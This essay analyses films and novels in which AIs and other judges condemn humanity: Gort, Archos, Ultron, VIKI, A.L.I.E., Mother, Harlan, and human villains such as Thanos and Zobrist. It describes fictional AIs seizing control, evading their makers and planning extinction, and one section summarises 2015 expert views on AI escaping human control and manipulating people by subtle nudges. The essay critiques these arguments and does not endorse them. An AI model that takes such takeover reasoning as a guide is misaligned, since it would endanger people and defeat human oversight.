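Bates's *Farewell to the Master* tells the story through Cliff Sutherland, a news photographer. A green ship appears in Washington, and two days later a godlike man and an eight-foot metal robot walk out. The man has just introduced himself as Klaatu and the robot as Gnut when a mentally unbalanced gunman in a tree shoots Klaatu dead. The gunman keeps crying that the devil has come to kill everyone on Earth. Gnut stops moving. The Smithsonian builds a new wing around him, and scientists subject him to high voltages, heat, acids and rays until they feel sure he can never work again.

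Only humans pass judgment on humanity in this version. A recorded lecture tells the museum's visitors that the killing will always shame the human race, and asks them to behave respectfully in case Klaatu's civilization sends someone to retaliate. Nobody does come. Gnut has been moving about at night, trying to recreate Klaatu from a recording of his voice. The recording is imperfect, so the copy soon dies, and Cliff suggests studying the original recording equipment to correct the flaws. As Gnut prepares to leave, Cliff asks him to tell his master, the Klaatu he will one day make, that the death was an accident, and Gnut replies that he himself is the master.

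Gnut could presumably have taken revenge on Washington at any time. He never says what he thinks of its people or accuses them of anything.

### The robot as police officer

The verdict on humanity came from Hollywood. According to TCM's account of the 1951 film's origins, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, the producer Julian Blaustein liked the shooting in Bates's story because it showed how people respond to the unknown. The screenwriter, Edmund North, kept the shooting and added a reason for the visit. He finished his outline in June 1950, just as the Korean War broke out, and Blaustein worried that the studio would no longer want a film about peace.

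In North's version, Klaatu survives the first shot, escapes from custody and lodges with a Washington family. Soldiers later kill him, but the robot, Gort, revives him long enough to give a speech. He explains that humans are a danger to their neighbors because they have nuclear weapons and will soon have spaceships. In the next part of the speech, much of which Scientific American reproduces, he says that his own and other civilizations have built "a race of robots" to police them. At the first sign of violence, the robots automatically act against the aggressor, and nobody can revoke this power. The Earth may join this system or carry on as before, but if people take their violence to other planets, the robots will reduce the Earth to "a burned-out cinder".

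This is nuclear deterrence without anyone to make the final decision. A threat to destroy a planet is hard to believe if someone must choose to carry it out, since by then it will have failed to prevent the attack. A machine that nobody can call off makes the threat believable, but it also makes any mistake final, and the film comes close to one. Booker Horror's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951, Director Robert Wise)* notes that Klaatu's death would have led Gort to retaliate with mass destruction. Klaatu has prepared for this by teaching a woman named Helen Benson the words "Klaatu barada nikto", and the Earth survives because she remembers them. Her success is at odds with his speech, because it shows that someone can call Gort off.

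An essay at Centauri Dreams raises the possibility that the machines are really in charge and Klaatu is their reassuring public face. That reading would bring the film close to Bates's ending. Gort does obey Klaatu's words, and Klaatu says the civilizations chose this arrangement. But if they cannot take back the robots' power, they have given themselves a master in matters of war, much as Colossus's makers did by accident.

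In the 1951 film, Klaatu objects only to human aggression against other planets. "It is no concern of ours how you run your own planet," he says. People could hunt whales to extinction or fight a nuclear war on Earth, and the robots would leave them alone. The film therefore falls just short of the trope, because the robots punish aggression rather than judge humanity as a whole. Klaatu also has a better claim to authority than Smith or VIKI, since he is acting in self-defense. He tries a milder remedy first, giving a warning and demonstrating his power by cutting off electricity around the world except where lives depend on it.

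The penalty is much harder to defend, because burning up the Earth would kill billions of people who had attacked nobody, along with all the animals. The film industry's censors were evidently less troubled by this threat than by Gort bringing Klaatu back to life. They told North that "only God can do that", and the filmmakers had to make the revival temporary.

### The robot as weapon

Derrickson's Klaatu lands in New York, where a soldier shoots him too. He asks to address the United Nations, and Regina Jackson, the US defense secretary, refuses. *Misanthropy, Hollywood style* (Black, 2008) quotes an exchange in which Jackson asks why he has come to "our planet" and he tells her that it isn't theirs.

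After escaping, Klaatu goes to a McDonald's to meet Mr. Wu, an alien who has lived among humans for seventy years. In the dialogue on IMDb, Wu reports that people are destructive and won't change. He says the tragedy is that they sense what will become of them but "can't seem to do anything about it," and Klaatu replies, "It's decided then."

Humanity's trial has one witness and no defense. Wu and Klaatu speak Mandarin while Helen, a scientist in the remake, sits at another table. Wu says only after the verdict that he will stay and die with these people because he loves them, which he left out of his official report.

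Klaatu orders small spheres to collect animals, which the aliens will return to the Earth once the people have gone. GORT, whom the military has taken to an underground base, then turns into the swarm that eats whatever people have made. The 1951 robots are meant to deter people from provoking them, but the 2008 GORT can't deter anyone because people don't learn his purpose until he has started. Christianity Today complains that the 2008 aliens act "without any warning", and this lack of warning is the biggest difference between the two films.

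Klaatu changes his mind while traveling with Helen and her stepson, Jacob, who at first wants people to kill the aliens. Jacob later begs Klaatu to revive his dead father. Klaatu cannot, and he watches Helen and the boy comfort each other at the grave. He then walks through the swarm to his ship and stops the attack. Electronic devices shut down all over the Earth, and the ship leaves.

### Why the makers replaced the bomb

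David Scarpa, who wrote the remake, thought the original was still relevant, but that the ways humanity could destroy itself had changed. He was thinking about Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, as he wrote. Keanu Reeves, who played Klaatu, told MTV News that the first film was about man against man and the new one was "more about man against nature", as Patheos reported.

Derrickson thought this was only partly right. Gizmodo reported him as saying that talk of a purely environmental message was exaggerated, and in an interview quoted by Patheos, he said the film was "also man vs. man". Klaatu combines the two charges in a line recorded on IMDb: "You treat the world as you treat each other." In the 2008 film, war and pollution are both symptoms of a defect in human nature, so giving up war, the only offense in the 1951 film, would no longer be enough.

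The 2008 filmmakers also disagreed with their predecessors about preaching. Wise usually avoided having actors state a film's point, but he told an interviewer that the "whole purpose" of the 1951 film was Klaatu's warning at the end. Scarpa cut the speech because he thought modern audiences wouldn't tolerate an environmental lecture. Derrickson told Fischer, in *Scott Derrickson for "The Day the Earth Stood Still"*, that he didn't consider the remake "a message movie". The worry about dialogue was reasonable, but cutting the speech had a large effect on the plot, because it removed the condition people could meet to save themselves and left Klaatu with only a punishment to carry out.

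Derrickson also left out the robot police because he disliked the original's fascist overtones. As a result, the remake replaces permanent rule by machines with a similarly sinister attempt at extermination.

### Whether the remake hates people

Only about a fifth of the film's reviews were favorable, and Derrickson said in a 2022 interview, quoted by Syfy, that it "did not turn out good". Some critics complained about its effects and slow plot, while Black objected to its morals. He argued that the original film's complaint about human fighting "has become a complaint against humans themselves", and that the remake has no tension because its makers found so little in humanity worth saving. He took the final images of stalled cars and slowing oil pumps as a utopia for everything except people.

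Black is right that Klaatu's first verdict is misanthropic, but Klaatu abandons it, and the audience is meant to be glad. Baylor University's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (Scott Derrickson, 2008)* reads the film more sympathetically, arguing that humanity wins its reprieve through a child's capacity to change, not because people are good underneath. Halwani's teacher takes much the same view of a failing student. Derrickson had a similar aim, saying in TheoFantastique's *Interview with Scott Derrickson* that he hoped viewers would see how mistakes and adversity often lead people to grow.

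An essay at Thought Leader, written during the coronavirus pandemic, defends the film on ecological grounds. It calls the film "more timely than ever" and stresses that humans, as moral creatures, are responsible for other living things. It also mentions a common remark of the time, that other species could manage without people but people could not manage without them, which is Klaatu's own argument about the Earth surviving humanity. But if people have this moral responsibility, they must be able to act on it, and Klaatu's verdict assumes that they can't. The essay's argument therefore supports sparing humanity better than it supports destroying it.

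### Whether few living planets justify the verdict

Klaatu begins his case by saying that very few planets can support complex life, so the universe must not lose this one. Discover's *If Aliens Decided to Destroy Humanity, Could We Blame Them?*, an essay by a physicist who had discussed the film with Derrickson on a panel, doubts the premise because a civilization a billion years older than ours might know of millions of planets with life. Astronomers have confirmed life only on Earth, so nobody here can check Klaatu's claim.

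Even if Klaatu is right about the numbers, he still needs to show that people will end complex life on Earth, not just damage it. The recorded losses are terrible but far short of that, and life has recovered from several mass extinctions over millions of years. Also, if living planets are rare, planets with a species that can study life, or write the Bach that Klaatu finds beautiful, must be at least as rare, so by his own reasoning the spheres should have saved some people.

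The new Klaatu's authority to judge humanity is another weak point. The 1951 Klaatu was protecting his own side, but Patheos wondered before the release what motive the new one could have, since pollution on Earth presumably threatens no other planet. Christianity Today asked what right the aliens had to interfere with a planet that was "more ours than theirs". Klaatu could answer that the Earth also belongs to its other species, and that a bystander may stop a crime without being its victim. Having nothing to gain might make him a fairer judge. But a fair judge would also hear humanity's defense, and Klaatu changes his mind after a few days with one family, which suggests he had not heard it. Christianity Today finds it odd that aliens who had watched people for decades had not already noticed that they love and forgive each other.

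### Whether people change only at the brink

Professor Barnhardt, a scientist, pleads with Klaatu and gets him to admit that his own people changed only when their sun was dying. Barnhardt concludes that humanity deserves its chance because "only at the precipice do we evolve."

This is a good reply to someone who thinks humans can never change, but its only evidence is one civilization that survived, and Klaatu has just said that most don't. A dying sun is also an easier political problem, since it threatens everyone and nobody profits from it. The people who profit most from oil and timber are often not the first to suffer from the damage.

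Barnhardt is also wrong that people change only at the brink, as the worldwide fall in birth rates shows. This error helps his case for sparing humanity, because a species that sometimes changes early is safer to spare than one that always waits. If he were right, the 2008 Klaatu would have had even more reason to tell people they had reached the brink, as the 1951 Klaatu did.

Wu's report suggests instead that people who can see a disaster coming and still can't stop it may lack a way to act together, which is a failure of institutions more than of character. Treaties and laws exist to deal with this problem. Discover's essay expresses regret that the remake "sidestepped questions of international cooperation", which had been central to the original. Derrickson seems to have understood the point, since he told Fischer that he liked the slogan "Don't change your light bulbs, change your leaders."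 Yet Klaatu relents because a boy and his stepmother reconcile, which is evidence that individuals can change but very little evidence that governments will.

### The price of being spared

When Helen asks Klaatu to stop the swarm, he warns that doing so will require sacrifices in "your way of life". Derrickson told Fischer that he chose not to work out what those sacrifices would be, and the film ends before anyone has to make them.

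The shutdown of machines at the end of the 2008 film would do enormous harm. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, and most depended on machines for food, clean water or medicine. If the shutdown lasted, trucks would stop supplying cities, hospitals would lose their equipment, and the pumps that cool nuclear reactors would fail. The 1951 Klaatu made exceptions for cases like these. Wildlife might not benefit much, since hungry people without fuel would hunt and cut down forests.

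Klaatu spares people because he now believes they can change, but he takes away their technology. This also contradicts his claim to Barnhardt that humanity's problem was not technology but humanity itself. Perhaps he means to keep them at the brink, where Barnhardt says they do their best work, but he never explains this.

Klaatu's own people didn't have to give up their machines. Derrickson wanted the aliens' technology to look "ecologically and biologically based", unlike human cars and airplanes. Barnhardt had asked Klaatu for technological help, and Klaatu refused. He could have shared the technology, or at least shut down humanity's machines gradually and with notice, before he sent a swarm to kill everyone.

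## Ultron and other machine judges, 2011 to 2026

Klaatu plans to rid the Earth of people so that its other species can live. Archos, the AI in Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), announces much the same plan less than fifteen minutes after it comes to life. Most of the AIs that followed on screen object to people for other reasons. Ultron, the best known of them, accuses people of waging war and refusing to change, and he often seems angrier with the man who built him than with humanity.

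### Archos and the worth of a worm

The opening chapter of *Robopocalypse*, reproduced by Worlds Without End, takes place in an underground laboratory. Nicholas Wasserman, a statistician, has switched on Archos, an AI, inside a cage that blocks every signal. He asks what it wants to learn about, and it answers "Life." It says that a single worm has more to teach than a lifeless universe, and that because life is rare, "I must preserve it and wring every drop of understanding from it."

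Archos then tells Wasserman that the time for man is over. It argues that people are biological machines for making ever more intelligent tools, and that they have nothing left to do now that they have made Archos. It adds, "You are not designed to live; you are designed to kill." It promises that forests will cover the cities and that new species will evolve to consume what people leave behind.

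Archos values living things for the knowledge it can get from them, so its argument only sounds like ecocentrism. An ecocentrist would want to keep a species even if it had nothing more to teach, and Archos has given no reason to do so. Its argument also counts against killing people, since a human being contains at least as much information as a worm. Later in the novel Archos keeps some people alive in labor camps and has machines operate on them, which fits a wish to study life much better than a wish to protect it.

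Archos's claim that people are obsolete is weaker still. Even if humanity had produced its successor, people would still have reasons to go on living, as parents do after they have children.

Archos has some immediate evidence for the charge of killing. It is the fourteenth trial, Wasserman admits that this has happened before, and he reaches for the fail-safe switch moments after pleading that people can learn. Archos therefore has Skynet's motive as well as its own. But it judges the species carelessly, relying on the behavior of one frightened man and a small set of records, and it doesn't ask to see the rest even though it suspects someone has "heavily edited" them.

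### What Ultron accuses people of

Roy Thomas and John Buscema introduced Ultron in Marvel's *Avengers* comics in 1968. In *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Zehr (2015) reports that a Marvel handbook lists Ultron's occupation as would-be conqueror and "enslaver of men". In *Building Ultron*, Godwin (2015) finds the comics version more frightening than the film's because it begins as an ordinary AI experiment that improves itself until nobody can control it.

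In the 2015 film, Tony Stark wants a program that can defend the Earth so that the Avengers, his team of superheroes, can go home. He and Bruce Banner finish it in secret, using an intelligence they found inside an alien stone. Ultron wakes up while they are at a party. He searches the internet, finds footage of wars along with Stark's phrase "peace in our time", and interrupts the party to announce his verdict. Some reviewers thought this happened too fast. Alex Abad-Santos, quoted on the blog Opus, complained that Ultron has barely been born before he wants to destroy everything.

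Ultron first objects to war. He calls the Avengers killers, and later mocks Captain America as "God's righteous man, pretending you can live without a war." Shmoop sees some truth in this, since a world without war would have little need for Captain America. But the complaint applies to soldiers, and most people have never killed anyone. At the party, Ultron proposes only the Avengers' extinction. Christianity Today's 2015 review describes this vendetta growing into a "god complex" and a judgment on everybody. Ultron never gives much of an argument for condemning people beyond the Avengers.

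Ultron also accuses people of stagnation, saying the Avengers want to protect the world but don't want it to change. In the version of the speech that SF Encyclopedia quotes, he tells his allies Wanda and Pietro Maximoff, "When the earth starts to settle, God throws a stone at it." He treats equilibrium as something to break up, which is nearly the reverse of Agent Smith's complaint that people fail to reach an equilibrium with their surroundings.

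SF Encyclopedia and Godwin both describe Ultron's mission as saving or protecting the planet, and he does talk of saving the world. However, neither quotes him on pollution or lost species, and his plan would be terrible for wildlife. He fits engines under a city in the fictional country of Sokovia, lifts it into the sky and intends to drop it as a meteor. Shmoop's *Ultron (James Spader)* says the impact would kill 99% of the population and leave, in Ultron's words, a world "made clean for the new man to rebuild."

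The fall alone wouldn't cause a mass extinction. If the piece of city is a disk of rock a kilometer across and 300 meters deep, and it falls from 100 kilometers, roughly where space begins, it would land with the energy of about 150 megatons of TNT (its mass times gravity times the height). That is three times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and enough to devastate a region. The asteroid that helped to kill the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons, so Ultron's engines would have to supply nearly all of the energy needed to match it.

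Even a big enough meteor wouldn't improve humanity because, as Shmoop points out, it would kill plenty of intelligent and compassionate people and spare some of the worst by luck. The survivors would mostly be people who lived far away and had food in storage. When Pietro asks who decides which people are weak, Ultron replies that life always decides, which presents him as a bystander to natural selection even though he is dropping the city.

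### A bad goal, a bad father or a grudge

The film supports at least three explanations for why Ultron turns on people, and each would require a different fix. If his goal was the problem, Stark should have written a better one. If Ultron took after his maker, Stark should have been more careful about what Ultron learned from. If Ultron acted out of a grudge, that would be harder to prevent, because he resents having a maker at all.

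Godwin favors the explanation that Ultron's goal was bad, writing that Ultron treats a directive to protect the planet as a "green light" for human extinction. McOwan (2015), in *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us*, compares this reasoning to a computer that prefers a stopped clock to one that runs two seconds slow. The stopped clock is exactly right twice a day and the slow one never is, so the computer chooses correctly if it counts only exact matches. Human extinction would likewise meet a goal of ending war, because a world without people has no wars. The 2021 animated episode "What If... Ultron Won?" takes this reasoning to its limit, as Ultron succeeds on Earth and then eliminates life throughout the universe, including species he had never accused of wrongdoing.

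The best evidence that Ultron's goal was misspecified is that he tries to launch nuclear missiles early on, before the Avengers have done much to anger him. But he is also interested in evolution and minds who made him, which wouldn't be true of a program that cared only about peace.

The Daily Beast's *Fear of An AI Planet* (2015) argues that Ultron takes after Stark. Ultron forms his character by reading Stark's files and conversations, and picks up Stark's ego, insecurity and desire to control. He also talks like a person. PopMatters notes that he flounces about, loses his temper and sometimes forgets a word mid-sentence. In one scene he unknowingly repeats a saying of Stark's to the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue, who concludes that Ultron must be one of Stark's creations. Ultron shouts "Stark is nothing!" and cuts off Klaue's arm.

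Ultron's plan also resembles Stark's. Captain America objects to Stark's secret program, saying that innocent people die whenever someone tries to win a war before it starts. Ultron is trying to do the same thing on a larger scale.

The Daily Beast rules out the alien stone as the source of the malice because the same stone gives life to the Vision, the benevolent AI who appears later in the film. The comparison also complicates the essay's own explanation, because Stark helped create both machines. Much of the Vision's mind comes from JARVIS, the program that runs Stark's house. Godwin suggests that JARVIS learned its ethics over years with Stark, whereas Ultron had only a few minutes of reading, which would explain why the two machines turned out differently.

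Ultron also has a grudge. When Wanda asks whether he has come to end the Avengers, he says, "I've come to save the world. But also...yeah." The two aims are compatible at that point, but he later abandons the mission to save the world. After the Avengers steal the body he has been building for himself, he declares that only metal will be left living in the world, which leaves no "new man" and nobody to improve. Hatred can't be the whole explanation, though, because AM, the torturer in Ellison's story, hates people at least as much and never feels a need to justify himself with talk of evolution.

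Stark's influence probably explains the most about Ultron's behavior. It accounts for his wish to impose peace by force, his jokes and his injured pride. His short upbringing explains why he copied Stark's faults but not Stark's attachment to people. His goal mattered too, because he acted on those faults in pursuing it.

### The Vision's answer

Stark and Banner install what remains of JARVIS in the body that the Avengers steal, and it becomes the Vision. The others have good reason to be nervous. "Maybe I am a monster," the Vision tells them in a line quoted by Shmoop, adding that he might not know if he were. Ultron had opened his case against the Avengers by asking how they could be worthy, and the Vision now picks up the hammer of Thor, another Avenger, which only the worthy can lift.

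At the end of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the Vision finds the last of Ultron's bodies in the woods. Ultron says that humans are doomed, and the Vision agrees. "But a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts," he says, and he calls it a privilege to be among humans. He then destroys Ultron.

VIKI expects people to destroy themselves and concludes that she must rule them, while Ultron thinks a doomed species may as well die now. The Vision expects the same end but draws neither conclusion, which shows how little the forecast proves. Unlike VIKI, he also counts himself among those who might be at fault, as Halwani asks of a sympathetic misanthrope.

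The Vision's reply is flawed as an argument because people's right to live shouldn't depend on a machine's taste. Another machine might find them ugly. The Vision also has no better claim to authority than Ultron. Stark and Banner made him much as they made Ultron, over Captain America's objections, and this time it turned out well. The Daily Beast observes that people can trust the Vision with almost unlimited power because he isn't human. That is a strange reason to trust him, since Ultron, made a few days earlier, wasn't human either and tried to destroy the world.

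### What critics and AI researchers said in 2015

Most AI researchers whom journalists asked about Ultron thought him implausible. McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, wrote that Ultron's "brittle logic" and indifference to life had little in common with AI systems that could already handle uncertainty mathematically. He took AI's opportunities to do harm more seriously, because computers were already deciding who got loans and picking out travelers for watch lists. But he doubted that systems built by different companies, in different languages and formats, would start cooperating unless people designed them to.

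The Motion Picture Association's *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* collected opinions from both sides. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, of the University of Washington, said that AI able to act against its designers was at least 25 years away. Her colleague Daniel Weld called the idea of an AI developing free will and trying to hurt people "pretty far fetched" and said he would worry more about an asteroid. In the film, Ultron tries to wipe out humanity by dropping a city to Earth like an asteroid. Weld also said that computers could not do 99.9% of what people can do, which is nowhere near true in 2026.

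James Barrat, who had written a book on the dangers of AI, worried about superintelligent machines because he expected them to want to survive and to pursue their goals very effectively. He thought that films in which humans always win might have dulled people to the risk. Godwin was worried too, for reasons that made Ultron look like a poor guide to the danger. He expected a real superintelligence to have motives that people couldn't read and to be patient enough to work by "gentle nudges", whereas Ultron explains his plans openly and uses bodies that the Avengers can fight.

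Zehr worried most that AI might come to operate independently of human control. He recommended an idea from the computer scientist Susan Epstein, who proposed building machines that leave some of the work to people. Such machines would be less convenient, but they would keep people involved.

Critics disagreed about Ultron's human traits. A scenario planner writing for GeekWire found them reassuring, arguing that real software would have no emotional grudges and that the wish to dominate the planet was one of the "human ambitions and foibles projected upon imagined inventions." The Daily Beast didn't expect a robot takeover either, but it pointed out that search engines and recommendation systems learn from what people write and do, so they can pick up human faults without anyone writing them in. That argument has held up better, because the leading AI systems of 2026 learn from vast amounts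 of human writing, which is closer to how Ultron got his character than the GeekWire writer expected.

### From *The 100* to *VisionQuest*

Several later machines also explain why they attack humanity. The examples below are too few to measure a trend, but they show that such machines now rarely claim to act on nature's behalf.

| Machine | Work | Charge | Remedy | Does it speak for nature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
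| Archos | *Robopocalypse*, 2011 | Killing, and having outlived their purpose | Removal, with some people kept for study | Yes |
| Ultron | *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, 2015 | War and stagnation | Removal | Hardly at all |
| A.L.I.E. | *The 100*, television, 2015–16 | Overpopulation | Removal, then control of survivors | No |
| Mother | *I Am Mother*, 2019 | Self-destruction | Removal, then raising better people | No |
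| PAL | *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, 2021 | Throwing machines away | Shooting everyone into space | No |
| Harlan | *Atlas*, 2024 | Self-destruction and harm to the planet | Removal of most people, control of the rest | In part |
| Ultron | *VisionQuest*, television, 2026 | None, by the end | Removal, called off | No |

A.L.I.E. comes closest to a pure case of a misspecified goal. Her creator tells her to make life better for humankind, she decides the root problem is too many people, and she launches nuclear missiles. Her complaint resembles the ecologists' idea of overshoot, but she cares about crowding only because it is bad for people.

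Mother is a robot who raises a girl in a bunker after an extinction that she turns out to have caused. She couldn't stand by while people destroyed themselves, so she set out to replace them with better ones. She teaches the girl a version of the surgeon's choice between one patient and five, and has already applied the same reasoning to the whole species. Her plan for the "new man" is closer to workable than Ultron's, and it requires her to kill the children who fail her tests.

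PAL, a phone assistant in a family comedy, turns on humanity when her inventor discards her for a newer product. She acts out of grievance, as Čapek's robots did in the trope's earlier form.

*Atlas*, a Netflix film with Jennifer Lopez, partly keeps the accusation that humans are destroying the Earth. The android Harlan led a revolt that killed three million people, then fled to another planet. He believes that people will ruin themselves and the Earth, and he wants to kill most of them so that machines can guide the rest. Much like *Age of Ultron*, the film opposes its villain with a friendly AI, here named Smith, which runs the heroine's armored suit.

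By then the best-known ecological argument in superhero films belonged to an alien, Thanos, rather than to a machine.

Ultron returned in *VisionQuest*, a Disney+ series that Marvel (2026) announced for October 14, 2026. James Spader plays him again, and he is lonelier than before. Redmond (2026), in *'VisionQuest' Dares To Ask*, identifies his real motivation as "connection". He takes the Vision's son to a pub and falls in love with Jocasta, another artificial being, who plans to put a tiny machine into every human brain. Her plan would have controlled people on VIKI's scale, but Ultron joins it mainly to be with her.

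In the finale, Jocasta's apparent murder turns Ultron against humanity again (Mathai, 2026, *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started In Avengers*). He sends the swarm toward London, where it will kill 9.3 million people in about eight minutes. The Vision traps him in an imaginary sitcom, where time runs faster, so that they can talk (Gooden, 2026, *VISIONQUEST Gave Us ULTRAVISION to Bring the Trilogy Full Circle*). Ultron says that grief is really fear, and that if people have to live with it they are better off dead.

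Ultron proposes to kill people out of pity. He has never made this argument before, and it accuses no one of wrongdoing. But most grieving people want to go on living, and he could have learned that by asking them.

The Vision again accepts the premise. He agrees that grief is fear and says love always leads to loss, but he also tells Ultron that he matters to him. A similar concession in 2015 had no effect on Ultron, but this time he calls off the swarm. Ryder (2026), in *Marvel's VisionQuest Ending Explained*, still thinks the Vision has only slightly reined him in.

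## Human villains who make the same argument, 2013 to 2020

Several popular villains of the 2010s who weren't machines also wanted to save the world by getting rid of people. Bertrand Zobrist in Dan Brown's *Inferno* (novel 2013, film 2016), Richmond Valentine in *Kingsman: The Secret Service* (2015) and Emma Russell in *Godzilla: King of the Monsters* (2019) are human, and Thanos in *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018) is an alien. These stories fall outside the trope because no machine judges anyone in them, but their villains go through the same four steps as Agent Smith. Comparing them with the machines gives some idea of what changes when the judge is a machine.

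### The two endings of *Inferno*

Zobrist is a billionaire geneticist who believes overpopulation will soon destroy humanity. Like VIKI, he fears for people more than for nature. He kills himself before the main story begins, leaving clues to a bag of engineered virus hidden underwater in Istanbul. Robert Langdon, a Harvard professor, follows the clues with Sienna Brooks, a doctor who turns out to have been Zobrist's lover.

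In the novel, Langdon and his allies arrive too late. The bag had dissolved a week earlier, and the virus has already spread around the world. It alters people's DNA so that about a third of them, at random, cannot have children, but it kills nobody. In the film, the virus would kill half the world's population, but Langdon's allies seal it in a container in time.

The plan in Brown's novel would reduce the population. If a third of women became sterile and nothing else changed, the worldwide average would fall from 2.3 children per woman to about 1.5, far below replacement. If the virus also sterilized a third of men and couples stayed together, only 4/9 of couples (2/3 × 2/3) could conceive. The average would then be about 1.0, and each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Later generations inherit the change, so the population would keep shrinking long after people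 stopped thinking it was too large.

Because Zobrist's virus doesn't kill, it is closer to what Næss and Sessions wanted than to Smith's cure. But they expected a gradual decrease in population, while Zobrist sterilizes billions of people without their knowledge. Brown gives the case against him to Elizabeth Sinskey, the head of the World Health Organization, who became infertile after medical treatment as a child. The novel ends with Brooks helping Sinskey's organization decide what to do next.

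The filmmakers avoid this difficult question. A viewer can oppose killing half of humanity without an opinion about population, and once the virus is contained there is nothing left to decide. They also turned Brooks, who tries to stop the virus in the novel, into a fanatic who dies trying to release it.

### A fever and an infection

Valentine, a technology billionaire, extends Smith's comparison of people to a virus. He explains that a body raises its temperature to kill a virus, and says, "Global warming is the fever, mankind is the virus." Brice Ezell's essay *Action Movies and the Ethics of Climate Malthusianism* (Genealogies of Modernity, 2020) quotes his full speech. Valentine says that either the host will kill the virus or the virus will kill the host, unless people reduce their own numbers first. This lets him present mass killing as a way to save some of humanity.

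Comparing global warming to a fever is no more accurate as biology than comparing humans to a virus. Warming isn't a defense the Earth directs at people, and it harms many species that did nothing to cause it. But Valentine does more than most of the machines to support the third step of the argument, that no milder remedy will work. He tells the US president that he gave up after "years of study, billions of dollars" and a lot of lobbying. His failure doesn't prove the claim, though, because other people were still trying.

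He hands out free SIM cards that can broadcast a signal that makes anyone nearby murderously violent. His wealthy supporters and the leaders who agree to his plan get protective implants, and he locks up many of those who refuse. By his own standard, he is saving the wrong people, since those he protects would almost all belong to the top tenth of emitters, who cause nearly half of the world's emissions.

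In *Godzilla: King of the Monsters* (2019), the scientist Emma Russell lost her son when giant monsters fought in San Francisco. She now works with eco-terrorists to wake more monsters, believing they will restore the balance of nature. In a speech from the film's trailer, quoted in NewsBusters' *Humans Are ‘the Infection’ in Godzilla, Aquaman Villain Declares War Over Pollution* (2018), she blames humanity for a mass extinction, says "We are the infection," and compares the monsters to a fever.

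Russell changes her mind because one of the monsters turns out to come from another planet and takes command of the rest, and because her own daughter is in danger. She dies luring that monster away. No one refutes her ecological argument, and the closing credits give it some support by showing news headlines about nature recovering where the monsters have been.

### Thanos's arithmetic

Thanos thought his home world had too many people and proposed killing half of them at random. They refused, and their civilization later collapsed. He concluded that the rest of the universe would collapse too. "It's a simple calculus," he tells his adopted daughter, Gamora, arguing that resources are finite and that life left unchecked "will cease to exist." He collects six magical stones, snaps his fingers and turns half of all living beings to dust.

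The calculation is easy to check for the Earth, which had about 7.6 billion people in 2018. Half of that is 3.8 billion, roughly the world's population in 1971. The population was growing by about 1.1% a year. At that rate, it doubles in

ln 2 / 0.011 ≈ 63 years

so the Earth would be back to 7.6 billion people by about 2081. The first time, the same increase took only 47 years, because the population grew faster in the 1970s.

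Halving a steadily growing population sets it back by one doubling time, whatever its size. Thanos would therefore have to repeat the killing every 63 years. He can't, because he destroys the stones soon afterward so that nobody can undo it.

But growth probably won't stay at 1.1%. If the survivors had the same birth and death rates as in the UN's projection, which peaks at about 10.3 billion, their population would peak at half that, a little over 5 billion, and never return to 7.6 billion. Growth would also have stopped without Thanos, though. His warning that life will destroy itself depends on endless growth, and if growth is endless, killing half of everyone only delays the disaster. He could still argue that a planet with 5 billion people is more pleasant than one with 10 billion, which may be true but is a much weaker reason to kill anyone.

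The snap wouldn't necessarily make the survivors better off either. If "half of all life" includes crops, livestock and fish, each survivor has about as much food as before. Michael Svoboda, writing for Yale Climate Connections (2018), points out that such a sudden loss would more likely cause economic collapse than balance. He also notes that empowering women is a peaceful way to slow population growth and eventually reverse it. Emissions would fall by about half at first, but they would fall nearly as far, without any deaths, if the top tenth of emitters stopped emitting.

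Thanos cites Gamora's home planet as his one success. He killed half its people when she was a child, and he says that children there now have full stomachs and clear skies, though nobody in the film checks this.

Ezell traces the argument to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who warned that improvements in food and technology lead to more people instead of better lives. He also links the villains to a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If total well-being is what matters, a large enough population with poor lives is better than a small one with excellent lives. Ezell thinks a similar calculation drives Valentine and Thanos, who want to turn the large population into the small one. But adding up well-being counts against their plans, since it favors more people. Parfit was also comparing populations that might exist, and preferring the smaller one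 is not in itself a reason to think it acceptable to kill people to reach it.

### What changes when the judge is a machine

| Judge | Exempts itself or an elite? | What drives it? | Does it change its mind? | Does anyone answer its argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zobrist, in the novel | No | Fear for humanity | No, but his follower does | Partly |
| Valentine | Yes, himself and his supporters | Frustration | No | No |
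| Thanos | Not openly, though he survives | Grief for his home world | No | No |
| Emma Russell | In part, since she shelters in a bunker | Grief for her son | Yes, when her plan fails | Hardly |
| Agent Smith | Yes, he is a machine | Disgust | No | No |
| VIKI | Yes, she would rule | Her reading of the First Law | No | Briefly, by Sonny |
| Klaatu | Yes, he is an alien | Concern for the Earth's other species | Yes | Partly, by Barnhardt |
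| Ultron, in 2015 | Yes, he is a machine | Resentment of Stark | No | Partly, by the Vision |

The clearest difference, shown in the first column, is that human villains belong to the species they condemn, so anyone can ask why they should survive. Valentine has no good answer. The question doesn't apply to a machine, which removes an easy reply to its argument but doesn't make the argument any better.

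Guilt also applies mostly to the human villains, because a machine isn't responsible for what people did before it existed. Ezell argues that guilt makes these villains interesting, since they are powerful men who helped cause the problems they want to solve, and Western audiences benefit from the same system. But Valentine and Thanos show little sign of blaming themselves. Russell comes closer, because she says "we" where Smith says "you". Her grief makes her easier to pity, but it is also a reason to doubt her judgment, just as Smith's disgust is a reason to doubt his.

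Being human doesn't make the villains noticeably more open to persuasion. Klaatu and Russell both relent because of a child, while no argument about resources moves anyone. (In an episode of the animated series *What If...?*, another hero does talk Thanos into finding other ways to save resources, but this happens in an alternate universe.)

In *There's Terrorism in The Lorax?*, a study of environmental violence in 32 films, Gould (2025) finds that the heroes rarely try to argue with the villains. When an undersea king tells Aquaman that people have poisoned the oceans, Aquaman replies that "we got some idiots running the show" but that there are some good things too. In *Batman & Robin*, Poison Ivy wants plants to take back the Earth, and Bruce Wayne invites her to a fundraiser for a botanic garden. Characters who oppose the machines in AI stories answer the argument only slightly better.

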